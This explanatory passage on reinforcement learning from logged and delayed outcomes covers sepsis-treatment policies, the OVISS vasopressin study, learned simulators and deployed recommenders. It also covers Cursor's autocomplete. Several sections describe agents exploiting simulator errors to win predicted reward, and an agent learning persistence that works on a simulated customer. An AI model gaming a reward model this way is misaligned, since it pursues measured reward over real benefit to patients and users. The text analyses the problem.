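The most likely flaw is the curse of horizon. Doctors gave close to the recommended amount of fluid 36% of the time. If each block were independent, a patient's treatment would match the policy on fluid for 14 blocks in a row about once in 1.6 million cases. Real treatment varies less between blocks than independence implies, so more records match, but the estimate still depends on a small and unusual group. To keep other records in the calculation, the researchers let the policy take some other action 1% of the time. A single departure from the recommendation then cuts a record's weight by a factor of about 2,400, if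 doctors were equally likely to give the recommended dose or the one they gave.

Earlier that year, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had described this problem using 19,275 sepsis patients from the same Boston database. Three of the AI Clinician's developers were co-authors. The researchers split the data at random 50 times, learned a policy from each training set and estimated its value on the rest. Plain weighting gave estimates many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. A model-based estimate varied much less but came to about 70, although a value of 50 would already mean that nobody died. The learned policy seemed better than the doctors under a weighted version of the doubly robust estimator, but that advantage disappeared with self-normalized weights alone, which aren't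 affected by the model's overestimates.

The recommendations were also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states, learned a policy, and repeated the process with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies chose the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. With 200 states, agreement with the original fell to 14%. The AI Clinician's developers chose the best-scoring of 500 models, but that doesn't show that its recommendations are the right ones. Gottesman and colleagues also kept the learned policy fixed and varied the clustering they used to model the doctors. The policy's lower confidence bound was above the doctors' upper bound in only 66.4% of those versions.

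### Why giving no treatment can score well

Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients receive aggressive treatment, and many die anyway. The records contain almost no examples of minimal treatment for them, so the algorithm overestimated its value. The AI Clinician's developers guarded against this by allowing only actions that doctors had taken reasonably often.

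The evaluation had a related problem. In a 2019 critique, Jeter and colleagues found that in most runs, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the weighted estimate for such a policy uses only patients who received no drugs, and that these patients are the healthiest. They added that the AI Clinician can't be benefiting from the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give.

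The explanation is probably right, but it weakens the defence. If the 750 states captured how ill each patient was, weighting would correct for the untreated patients being healthier. It doesn't, so either the states leave out some information about severity or there are too few matching records for a reliable estimate. Both problems could favour any dose, not just zero, that doctors tend to give to the healthier patients in a state.

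The developers had stronger answers to other criticisms. Jeter and colleagues had tried to reproduce the system with their own model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the original system, and they don't cover the decision whether to start treatment at all. Jeter and colleagues had also proposed rewarding the agent for keeping blood pressure at a target. Komorowski and colleagues replied that trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets, and that treatments that improve short-term measurements can worsen survival. Training on survival avoids this problem, but the agent then gets only one reward, at the end of each record.

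They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This is evidence of overlap for single decisions in those states, but not for long sequences of decisions.

### Matching the algorithm or needing no drug

Patients did best when their doses matched the algorithm's recommendations. This seems like more direct evidence because it compares real deaths, but the published percentages suggest another explanation. Doctors gave no vasopressor 83% of the time and the algorithm would have given none 70% of the time, so they must have agreed on no vasopressor at least 53% of the time. Since doses matched 58% of the time in total, at least nine in ten matches were cases where the doctor gave no vasopressor and the algorithm recommended none.

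Patients who don't need vasopressors are less ill, and the doctor and the algorithm can easily agree on a dose of zero. A patient in shock needs a dose that changes from hour to hour, so the two will seldom pick the same one. The researchers found that deaths rose with the gap between the real and the recommended dose, in either direction, but this would happen even if the algorithm's advice were worthless.

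### What the records blur

Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, trained a different kind of model on sepsis records. The model consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, but doctors had given them to such patients only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. The researchers warn that this difference doesn't mean the doctors were wrong, because families often decide, after talking to the doctor, to end life-prolonging treatment, and the data didn't include those decisions.

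The AI Clinician's developers tried to remove such cases. They excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were no longer receiving them when the record ended, and died within 24 hours. This rule also excludes patients who died because doctors stopped vasopressors too early but keeps those who survived the same decision, so stopping the drugs looks safer than it is.

The AI Clinician averages a patient's measurements over the same four-hour block in which it adds up the treatment, so the average can include the treatment's effects. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 50 for the first hour, the doctor starts a vasopressor, and the pressure is 70 for the next three hours. The average is 65, so the record shows a doctor giving the drug to a patient with a pressure of 65, although the drug helped to produce that number. At the bedside, the agent must choose a dose when the pressure is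 50, before the next four hours have happened. Pairing each treatment only with earlier measurements would avoid this. Laboratory results have the same problem, because the records list them at the time the sample was taken, and doctors saw some of them only later.

A test on old records can't reveal such errors if the analyst has processed the test data in the same way. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a 2026 simulation study, examines the related practice of fitting irregularly timed decisions to a fixed schedule. Agents trained on such data adapted poorly when decisions came at unpredictable times, and the standard retrospective evaluation did not detect the weakness. According to the study, a falsely good score could lead researchers to start a clinical trial too soon.

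Shorter blocks should reduce the distortion. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) found that blocks of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall, although the pattern varied with the learning setup. They too judged the policies from records. Shorter blocks also mean more decisions per patient, so fewer records match a new policy at every decision.

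### OVISS: a single decision

A more recent study avoids some of these problems by addressing a narrower question. Doctors usually treat *septic shock*, the most dangerous form of sepsis, with the vasopressor norepinephrine, and may add a second drug, vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), used reinforcement learning to decide when to add it. Every hour, the model's only choice was whether to start vasopressin. The study covered 14,453 patients at 232 hospitals. The researchers trained the model on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals, and tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from elsewhere.

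In the outside hospitals, the learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, compared with 31% in practice, and at a median of four hours after shock began instead of five. The researchers compared patients according to whether their treatment in each period matched the rule, using inverse-probability weights to adjust for recorded differences. The odds ratio for death with matched care was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of patients die when care differs from the rule, about 35% die when it matches.

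The study took hidden confounding seriously. Its analysts checked, for example, that the method didn't find an effect on a meaningless outcome, namely whether death fell in an odd or even time block. They also calculated an *E-value*, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result. Because death is common here, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the ratio of risks, 0.90. Its inverse is R = 1.11, and

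$$E=R+\sqrt{R(R-1)}=1.46$$

To explain away the association between matched care and death, a hidden factor would have to be related to both by a risk ratio of at least 1.46, after accounting for everything in the record. The same formula gives only 1.27 for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, 0.91. A doctor's unrecorded impression that a patient is getting worse could easily be that strongly related to death.

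It is harder to say which way such a factor would push the result. Doctors tended to save vasopressin for sicker patients, and if they were also responding to unrecorded signs of illness, early use, which the rule favours, would look worse than it is. But doctors may also withhold a second drug from patients they expect to die, and hospitals that start it early may provide better care in other ways. Both would make early use look better than it is. The study can therefore show that care matching the rule was associated with fewer deaths in several sets of records, but not that following the rule would prevent deaths.

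The choice of reward is another weakness. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a 2025 review on a website that appraises intensive-care research, the model gained one point for each hour a patient survived and extra points for improvements in measures such as blood pressure, and lost 20 points for a death. Without the extra points, the model earns the same reward for a patient who recovers and leaves intensive care after 24 hours as for one who dies after 44. When the researchers gave the parts of the reward other than death equal weight, the learned policy's estimated reward was no longer higher than the doctors'. The review also points out that the learning method did not penalize actions that doctors had never taken in a given state.

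Results in another intensive care study were also sensitive to the reward. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) trained 69,120 models to set ventilators for patients with COVID-19. They produced two policies from each model, one with limits on sudden changes and one without, and 17,182 of these policies scored well. When they changed the balance between short-term and final rewards in the evaluation, 44% of those policies did poorly.

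### Vasopressin in randomized trials

According to The Bottom Line, earlier randomized trials of vasopressin in sepsis, including VASST and VANISH, found no significant reduction in deaths and little improvement in kidney function. Those trials didn't adapt the timing to each patient, as a learned rule can. But a rule that treats 87% of patients is not very selective, so its effect should resemble that of giving the drug early to nearly everyone. In OVISS, care that matched the rule was also associated with roughly half the odds of needing a machine to take over kidney function (odds ratio 0.47). That is hard to reconcile with the trials, so at least part of the difference probably reflects which patients got the drug early.

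The trials don't refute the rule either, because they may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. A trial of the rule against usual care could settle the question. The rule can benefit only patients whose treatment it changes. If those are the 56% who would newly receive vasopressin, and their risk of death falls from 40% to 35%, the average risk across all patients falls by 2.8 percentage points. By the sample-size rule, a trial would need about 4,800 patients per group to detect that difference.

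### From one hospital to another

Both studies tested their policies on outside records, which protects against choosing a model that beat many others by luck. Hidden confounding could still explain a result that holds up across hospitals, because doctors in different hospitals may respond to the same unrecorded signs, which would put the same bias in every database.

Practice also differed among the hospitals that Kalimouttou and colleagues used for outside testing. The doses are median amounts of norepinephrine, in micrograms per kilogram per minute, at the time vasopressin was started or would have been started.

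| Records | Patients given vasopressin | Patients under the rule | Dose at the doctors' start | Dose at the rule's start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Boston hospital | 48% | 87% | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 208 hospitals across the US | 20% | 89% | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| A Pennsylvania hospital group | 24% | 87% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

In the Californian hospitals that supplied the training data, doctors started vasopressin at a dose of 0.14. The rule recommends starting it about equally early everywhere, so it differs most from what doctors did in the American and Pennsylvanian records, and fewer of those patients can be used to evaluate it.

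Databases may also record the same fact differently. In the OVISS data, 9% of the Boston patients were on a ventilator at some point, compared with 75% in Pennsylvania. Among the AI Clinician's patients, who came from the same Boston hospital and were not all in shock, 55% were ventilated. The 9% probably reflects the database more than the patients, yet ventilation is one of the model's inputs. The AI Clinician's developers also had problems with records, and left out 331 of the 459 intensive-care units in their second database because the records of doses were incomplete. A working system would have to handle incomplete records or not be used in such units.

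### At the bedside

Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a registry entry for a later study by Imperial College London, describes a first experiment in "shadow mode", in which off-duty doctors reviewed the system's advice on batches of patient data. The next experiment would test whether it is feasible to run the system in real time at the bedside in four British intensive-care units, with 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients. In early 2026 the registry still listed the study as not yet enrolling and described a large randomized trial as a future step.

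More than seven years after the original paper, the argument that the AI Clinician saves lives still relies on old records. Some doctors will reject its advice, so a trial would have to compare patients by whether their doctor was randomly assigned to see the advice, not by whether the doctor followed it.

If the system really cut deaths from 16.4% to 7.8%, and doctors followed it, a trial with about 230 patients per group would probably detect the difference. A reduction of one percentage point is far more plausible and would still save many lives, but detecting it would take about 21,000 patients per group.

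## Can a learned simulator stand in for slow real-world outcomes?

A trial that could detect a one-percentage-point drop in sepsis deaths would need more than 40,000 patients. In a simulator, an agent could treat that many patients in minutes and start again after every mistake. Researchers often train agents in simulators, and when no simulator exists, they fit one to logged records. A learned simulator is useful only if its simulated patients or customers respond to a new policy roughly as real ones would.

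### Practising inside a model

A world model takes a situation and an action and predicts the next situation and the reward. The outcome models of the direct method do this for one step. A world model can feed each prediction back in as the next starting point, so it can play out a whole treatment or sales campaign. Training usually follows a loop that Richard Sutton called Dyna around 1990:

1. From real records, the developers fit P̂(x′ | x, a), the probability of each next situation, and r̂(x, a), the expected reward.
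2. The agent practises. It picks an action, the model draws the next situation, and the agent updates its policy on the predicted rewards.
3. The agent acts in the real world for a while, and the developers record what happens.
4. They add the new records, refit the model and go back to step 2.

A learned simulator helps with delay because it learns from every step. A company whose contracts take twenty weeks to close can record in its first month how customers change from week to week, and then chain twenty one-week predictions together. Tran and colleagues used the same idea to predict the long-term effect of continuing actions.

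Practising in a simulator does not add evidence about real customers. Suppose 2% of customers buy after message A and 2.1% after message B, and a company has sent each message to 5,000 people. By chance, 105 people bought after A and 95 after B, a difference well within the noise. A model fitted to this log will simulate customers who prefer A. If the agent then practises on a million simulated customers, A will appear better by about seven standard errors, even though B is actually better.

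### How one-step errors accumulate

Suppose 5% of a company's subscribers cancel each month, but its model predicts 4%. After one month, the model is wrong by one percentage point. After three years, 15.8% of the subscribers remain, while the model predicts 23.0%, which is about 46% more.

The standard bound describes the worst case. Let ε be the largest share of cases in which the model's next situation differs from the real one, when the two are matched up as closely as possible. Let ε_r be the largest error in the predicted reward. If the reward at each of T steps lies between 0 and 1, then for any policy π,

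$$|\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)|\;\le\;T\,\varepsilon_r+\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

The first term adds up the reward errors, and the second covers the effect of wrong turns. A wrong turn at step t can make all T − t later rewards wrong, and those numbers add up to T(T − 1)/2. With perfect reward predictions and ε = 1%, the estimate can be off by up to 0.45 out of a possible 10 after ten steps, and by up to 49.5 out of 100 after a hundred. If the only reward is a yes-or-no outcome at the end, the largest possible error is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ, about 10 percentage points after ten steps and 63 after a hundred.

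Many real systems do better than this because the influence of their past states fades. In the earlier customer example, always sending message A keeps 90% of interested customers interested and makes 30% of the others interested, so the interested share settles at 75%. A model that estimated 91% instead of 90% would settle at 76.9%, and its error would stay below two points however long the simulation ran. Errors build up most when changes are hard to reverse, as with cancellations and deaths.

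### Agents find the errors

An agent that searches for the highest predicted reward will also find actions whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose a company has sent its customers between zero and three renewal reminders, and renewal rates rose from 50% to 56%, two points for each reminder. A straight-line model fits this log perfectly and predicts a 90% renewal rate after twenty reminders. An agent allowed to send twenty will do so, although real customers might leave after the sixth.

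One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model is unsure:

$$\tilde r(x,a)=\hat r(x,a)-\lambda\,u(x,a)$$

Here u measures uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for u is the disagreement among several models fitted to different random parts of the data. If ten flexible models predict an average of 75% for twenty reminders, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and 56% for three reminders, with a standard deviation of one point, then λ = 2 gives scores of 45% and 54%, and the agent sends three. This applies the pessimism of offline reinforcement learning to a model. It works only if the models disagree where they are wrong. Ten straight-line models would all predict about 90% for twenty reminders, so the penalty would hardly change the score.

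Another remedy is to keep the simulated sequences short. The agent starts from a recorded situation, simulates perhaps five steps, and uses a value function to estimate what follows. With ε = 1%, at most 4.9% of these sequences can go wrong. But the value function has to be learned from real outcomes, and the starting points come from the policy that was running when the records were made. If nobody collects new records as the agent changes, it never practises in the situations its new policy would lead to.

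### Simulating confounded records

Neither remedy helps if the log omits the reasons for past actions. In the lung-infection example, the files did not record how ill each patient was. A simulator fitted to those files would predict that 58% of patients recover on the strong drug and 72% on the standard one. It would correctly predict a 65% recovery rate under the doctors' own policy. It would also pass a test on the next thousand patients, as long as the same doctors chose the drugs.

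An agent trained in this simulator would learn to give everyone the standard drug, with a predicted recovery rate of 72%. The actual rate would be 60%, five points lower than under the doctors and ten points lower than if everyone got the strong drug. Ten models fitted to the same files would produce the same wrong numbers, so a penalty for disagreement between models would not reveal the error.

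The g-formula from medical statistics is a small world model of this kind. It needs overlap and a record without hidden confounders, whether it simulates two steps or a thousand. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators*, a review, describes GYMIC, a sepsis simulator that its developers fitted entirely to the Boston intensive-care database used to build the AI Clinician, so an agent trained in GYMIC would inherit the problems of those records.

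### A simulator built on known mechanism

A simulator can avoid this problem if its equations come from experiments on how the system works. The best-known medical example, the UVA/Padova simulator, models type 1 diabetes, a disease that damages insulin-making cells, so patients have to inject insulin. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, and too much can make it dangerously low. The simulator's equations describe how the gut absorbs a meal, how glucose moves through the body and how insulin acts on it. The simulated effect of a dose doesn't depend on why someone gave it.

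The simulator contains 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) and also models the errors of glucose sensors and insulin pumps. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted it as a substitute for animal trials of automated insulin delivery, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. Developers still have to test their systems on people after that.

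Even with good equations, the simulator had errors that an agent could have exploited. The 2008 version underestimated low blood glucose, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, so an agent practising in it would have seen too little of the harm from high insulin doses. The 2013 version made insulin act differently at low glucose levels and added glucagon, the hormone that raises glucose again. Both versions treated every hour of the day alike, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. The 2017 version made the strength of insulin's effect vary over the day. After nine years of corrections from real measurements, the simulator's glucose curves over a day closely matched those from patients' sensors, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*.

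There is less evidence on policies. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes RL-DITR, which learned insulin doses by interacting with a patient model. Its developers moved it from simulation to the clinic in stages. In a trial with 16 patients, average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and no patient had severely low blood sugar. The trial had no comparison group, so some of the fall may have come from closer care. With only 16 patients, the true rate of severe lows could be as high as 17%. The trial shows that doctors could use the policy, but it can't show whether the gain matched what the model predicted.

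Glucose responds to a meal within hours, so an agent can also learn directly from patients. In *Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises* (Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues, 2024), a system adjusted the doses of 15 adults over 16 weeks. The share of time they spent with low glucose after high-fat meals fell from 5.3% to 1.8%, again without a comparison group. A randomized trial of another learned dosing feature began in February 2025, with 16 participants who each use an insulin system both with and without the feature. ClinicalTrialsFinder's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* lists the trial as still recruiting.

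The equations also don't cover what patients and clinics do. Most simulators assume that the agent controls the insulin directly, but in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) the agent makes recommendations that a patient may not follow. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) shows why this matters, using simulated patients with high blood pressure or type 2 diabetes. One policy was trained assuming a fixed availability of treatment actions. When actions became more available, its blood pressure benefit rose only from 11.3 to 11.8 mmHg. A policy that took availability into account recommended more aggressive treatment and did better at every level of availability.

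*DiabAgent* (2026) proposes to fit a simulator of each patient's physiology to their own sensor and device records, then test it on held-out records. This test would detect a simulator that predicts badly under the patient's current habits. But if the patient always takes insulin with large meals, the records give little evidence about what would happen if they skipped or doubled a dose.

### A simulator learned from shop records

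No one has equations that predict what shoppers will do, so a platform has to learn its simulator from their behaviour. In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) built one for the search engine of Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. For each search, the engine picks a set of numbers that determines how it ranks the products. The customer then buys something, turns the page or leaves.

The researchers first ran a random ranking policy on a share of Taobao's traffic and collected about 400 million records. They then trained two models:

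- A customer generator invents customers with search requests, while a second network tries to tell them from real ones. Such generators tend to produce only the most common types, so the researchers added terms that reward variety and a realistic mix of types.
- A behaviour model learns how customers respond to what they see. It also trains against a network that tries to tell simulated interactions from real ones, and it learns an imitation of the search engine at the same time, so that the customers can respond to different rankings.

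The simulated customers matched the real ones in their mix of search categories and spending power, in how often each group bought, and in how purchases rose and fell over a day. But agents exploited the simulator. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm could produce policies that did well in it and poorly on the real site. Shi and colleagues noticed that most recorded actions were small, so they reduced the reward for unusually large ones:

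$$r'=\frac{r}{1+\rho\,\max\{\lVert a\rVert-\mu,\,0\}}$$

Here ‖a‖ is the size of the action, ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01, so a sale after an action of size 0.51 counts as two thirds of a sale. On the real site, the policy trained with this penalty always sold more than the one trained without it.

In live tests, a purchase took place on 10.1% of the result pages from the simulator-trained policy, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for two policies that imitated the records of past purchases. By the sample-size rule, detecting the smaller gap takes about 160,000 page views per policy, which is little traffic for Taobao, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. The ordering of the policies therefore carried over to live use, but it is unclear whether the size of the gain did too, because the researchers did not publish the simulator's forecast next to the live result. They also compared the policy with two simple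 alternatives they had built themselves, so the test gives little evidence of how it would do against a mature ranking system.

The random policy is probably a large part of why the simulator worked. It provided overlap and removed hidden confounding, which few companies' ordinary logs do. The task was also short, with feedback within minutes. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objects that Virtual Taobao contains no specific products and that the agent's actions don't affect the user's next round. Virtual Taobao therefore can't show whether a ranking that increases sales today will annoy users and lead them to shop elsewhere next month.

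The simulator also went out of date. Shi and colleagues trained a policy in a simulator built from one day's data, then tested it in simulators built from data collected a day, a week and a month later. The policy's advantage over random ranking shrank with time. When they built the simulators by copying recorded behaviour, the policy did worse than random ranking after a month.

### Language models that play people

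Shoppers who can only buy, turn the page or leave are much easier to model than people who write replies. Many developers now use a language model to simulate the customer, although Cursor considers users harder to simulate than their computers.

Comparisons with real people suggest that these models predict average responses better than individual ones. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Robb Willer and colleagues had GPT-4 play the respondents in 70 American survey experiments. The effects it predicted had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones, and the correlation was no lower for unpublished experiments that the model could not have read about. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues gave models detailed data on particular people and compared the resulting "digital twins" with those people in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a twin's answers and the person's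 averaged only about 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's.

An agent needs accurate averages to choose one message for a whole market, and accurate individual predictions to tailor messages to each customer. Simulated averages may also be accurate for products. Benjamin Maier and colleagues (2025) had models write reactions to personal-care products and converted the text into ratings. The ratings agreed with 57 real consumer surveys about 90% as well as repeats of those surveys would. But the surveys measured what people said they would buy, and many people don't buy what they say they will.

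All these comparisons used questions that people had written beforehand. An agent that trains against a simulated customer will try thousands of approaches and keep whatever works on it. If polite persistence works better on the simulated customer than on real people, the agent will learn to persist. Close agreement between simulated and real answers to ordinary survey questions doesn't rule this out.

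### Predicting consequences before training on success

Researchers have also begun to teach language-model agents to predict the effects of their own actions before training them on task success. The agents still act in a real test environment. Researchers hope that an agent that understands its surroundings will need fewer successes to learn from.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a method called RWML:

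1. The model attempts tasks, and the researchers store every action with the situation before it and the response that followed.
2. They discard most of the cases that are easy to predict.
3. The model predicts the response to each action. Another model turns the predicted and the real text into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the prediction earns a reward of 1 if the two are close enough and 0 otherwise.
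4. The model then trains on task success in the usual way.

On ALFWorld, the simulated household from the credit-assignment experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 13.0% of the time initially, 32.6% after learning only to predict, 81.0% after training on success alone, and 87.9% after both. On τ²-Bench, where an 8-billion-parameter model handles customer-service requests from a customer played by another language model, the model succeeded 38.0% of the time after training on success alone and 43.7% after both stages. All figures are averages over three runs.

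The gains are moderate. Several methods that credit individual steps have reported more than 90% on ALFWorld with a model of the same size. The gains also depended on the form of the training. When the researchers trained the model to reproduce the exact wording of each response, its success on ALFWorld fell to 2.8%. Later training on success raised it to 80.4%, no better than if they had skipped the first stage.

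Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, studied puzzles that are unfamiliar to language models, such as Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets. Training on success alone made a 1.5-billion-parameter model narrower. The chance that at least one of its eight attempts at a Sokoban puzzle succeeded fell from 47.3% to 34.0%. Their method, SPA, adds a description of the board, such as the coordinates of the player and the boxes. It also has the model play and predict each next board, then trains it on a record of that play with the true boards filled in. The table shows the success rate of a single attempt.

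| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 25.6% | 22.1% | 0% |
| Task success, with board descriptions | 52.7% | 27.6% | 39.1% |
| SPA: board descriptions and prediction first | 59.8% | 70.9% | 59.6% |

Most of the improvement on Sokoban came from describing the board better. Learning to predict helped more than better descriptions on FrozenLake, a grid where the player must avoid holes. Rewarding accurate predictions during the main training worked less well than learning to predict beforehand, perhaps because the extra reward competed with the task.

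Learning to predict responses is attractive when outcomes are slow, because responses arrive long before results. A sales agent could learn from every customer's reply, including replies from people who never sign. But an agent rewarded for closely matching the real response will learn to predict the most typical one. If 2% of customers buy, "no purchase" is right 98% of the time, and the agent could score well without learning anything about what leads to a sale. Scoring predicted probabilities, as Turtel and colleagues did for news events, would reward the agent for learning which customers are more likely to buy.

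Chen and colleagues add that their model's predictions depend on the policy that collected the data, because the model makes each prediction while reasoning about what it plans to do. They therefore use the model only as a starting point for further training and don't let the agent practise inside it.

### What a simulator has to be checked against

A simulator can be accurate under the old policy and wrong under a new one, so developers have to compare its predictions with what happens when the policy changes. The cleanest way is to assign real people at random to the old or the new policy and measure the difference in the long-term outcome. Correctly predicting behaviour a week ahead is weaker evidence, because small errors can accumulate before that outcome occurs.

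A company with many past experiments can partly test a simulator right away by giving it both policies from each experiment and comparing the predicted difference with the measured one. Shi and colleagues' live tests provide only two such comparisons. With fifty, a company could see whether the simulator ranks policies correctly and whether it exaggerates their effects. The company would still have to fit the simulator without data from those experiments, and a trained agent may find policies more unusual than any its staff have tried.

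A new check takes as many real outcomes as any other experiment, so using a simulator needs fewer customers only because fewer policies are tested. Detecting a 5% improvement on a 2% purchase rate requires 314,000 customers per group, so testing a hundred candidates against the old policy would take nearly 32 million customers, while testing the three that a simulator ranks highest would take about 1.3 million. If the simulator's ranking is worthless, the live test will probably show no gain, and the company will have lost time but not adopted a bad policy. The test still has to run until the outcomes arrive, so if a contract takes twenty weeks to close, the company will wait at least that long to find out whether the simulator was right.

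## What have deployed AI systems learned from live outcomes?

A company with enough users can train on how people respond to the real product instead of using a simulator. Companies have trained recommendation engines this way for years, and several now train language models this way too. In nearly all of these systems, the feedback arrives within minutes or hours of the action.

### YouTube's recommender

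In 2019, engineers at Google described training part of YouTube's recommender with a policy-gradient method. This part proposes a short list of videos from a catalogue of millions, which a separate system then ranks. The reward used in training covers what the user watches over the next 4 to 10 hours.

The training records came from other versions of the recommender, so a learner that ignored this would favour whatever those versions had shown most. The engineers simulated the problem with ten videos worth 1 to 10 points and a logging policy that showed the worst video 10 times in 55 and the best once in 55. Without a correction, the learner ends up recommending each video in proportion to its value times its logging probability, so the best and worst videos each get 10/220, or 4.5%, of the recommendations. With importance weights, the learner finds the best video.

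In the live system, the engineers multiplied each update by two factors:

$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\times K\,\bigl(1-\pi(a\mid x)\bigr)^{K-1}$$

The first factor is the importance weight, which they capped at about 20. They had to estimate the propensities with a model because they didn't control some of the logging systems. The second factor accounts for users seeing several videos at once. If the system draws K videos, a video with probability π per draw appears with probability 1 − (1 − π)^K, and the factor is the derivative of that expression with respect to π. With K = 16, a video with a 30% chance per draw already has a 99.7% chance of appearing. Raising its probability would have little effect, so the factor multiplies its update by 0.08. For a video with a 0.1% chance per draw, the factor multiplies the update by 15.8.

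*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) collects the live results:

| Change | Effect on watch time |
|---|---|
| Add training data from 5% of users who got partly random recommendations | +0.07% |
| Add importance weights | No significant change |
| Add the factor for several videos | +0.85% |
| Raise the cap on the weights from about 20 to about 148 | −0.52% |

The importance weights raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53% and nearly tripled the share of proposals from outside the previous favourites. Each test compared a new version with the one before it, so the gains can't simply be added together. Rawat points out that no test isolated the benefit of counting later viewing. The weight corrects for how often the old system chose a video, but not for how the new policy changes what users do afterwards. YouTube's result is therefore good evidence that correcting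 a biased log helps, but weak evidence that the system learned from delayed effects.

Later researchers have tried to include those effects. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) multiply the weights of several successive recommendations, as the curse-of-horizon formula requires, but limit how many they include. On a public log of music listening, their policy had a higher estimated reward per session than policies trained with two standard methods. They tested it only offline, with a model of how listeners respond. They also say that two newer recommenders in live use, OneRec and OxygenREC, learn to agree with a ranking model's scores and don't optimize long-term reward.

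### What the production systems have in common

Rawat looked for documented industrial uses of reinforcement learning outside games and robotics and found few. Most involve recommendations, notifications, advertising bids, ride dispatch, stock control or video compression.

Meta's bidding system is typical. Advertisers let Meta bid for them, and a formula with a couple of dozen adjustable numbers sets each bid. The engineers kept the existing formula and improved its numbers. For two weeks, they randomly varied the bids by about 5% on a fraction of the traffic, which lowered performance by about half a percent, and trained on 1.2 billion minute-by-minute records. Then they deployed only the improved numbers. In two live tests of about 50 billion ad displays each, Meta's performance measure rose by 0.17% and 0.16%. If a tenth of the traffic took part in the experiment, the gain would make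 up for the lost performance in less than a week.

Alibaba's bidding system shows how a small test can mislead when advertisers compete. On ten advertisers who shared no keywords, a learned policy raised purchases per unit of spending by 35%. When a thousand competing advertisers used the same method, the gain was only 6%, because the agents were bidding against one another. The gain rose to 13% when each agent's reward also included the combined result of all advertisers.

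According to Rawat, the successful systems make many decisions, record the probability of each one and get frequent feedback. The learner controls one narrow part of a system that already works well, and the company can limit the damage from mistakes and run a live comparison. The measured gains are typically one or two percent. The survey found no confirmed deployments in healthcare and only tests on historical data in finance. Companies don't publish everything, so the survey probably missed some uses, but the lack of confirmed healthcare deployments is unsurprising after the sepsis studies.

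### Cursor's autocomplete

Cursor trains two language models on its users' reactions. The first, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit as they type, and the programmer can accept it with one key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025).

The reward has to teach the model when to stay silent as well as what to suggest. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the programmer would accept with probability p, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

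$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The expected reward is positive only if p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%, so the model learns to suggest an edit only in those cases. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion.

Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. The new model therefore interrupted programmers less but did not give them more useful code. These are Cursor's own figures, and Jain does not say whether the company assigned users to the two models at random.

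The policy-gradient formula assumes that the current model made the recorded choices, so Cursor trains on fresh, or *on-policy*, data. Importance weights could in principle correct for using older records, but they can become enormous for long pieces of text. Cursor releases each new version to users and collects their reactions. In September 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours per step.

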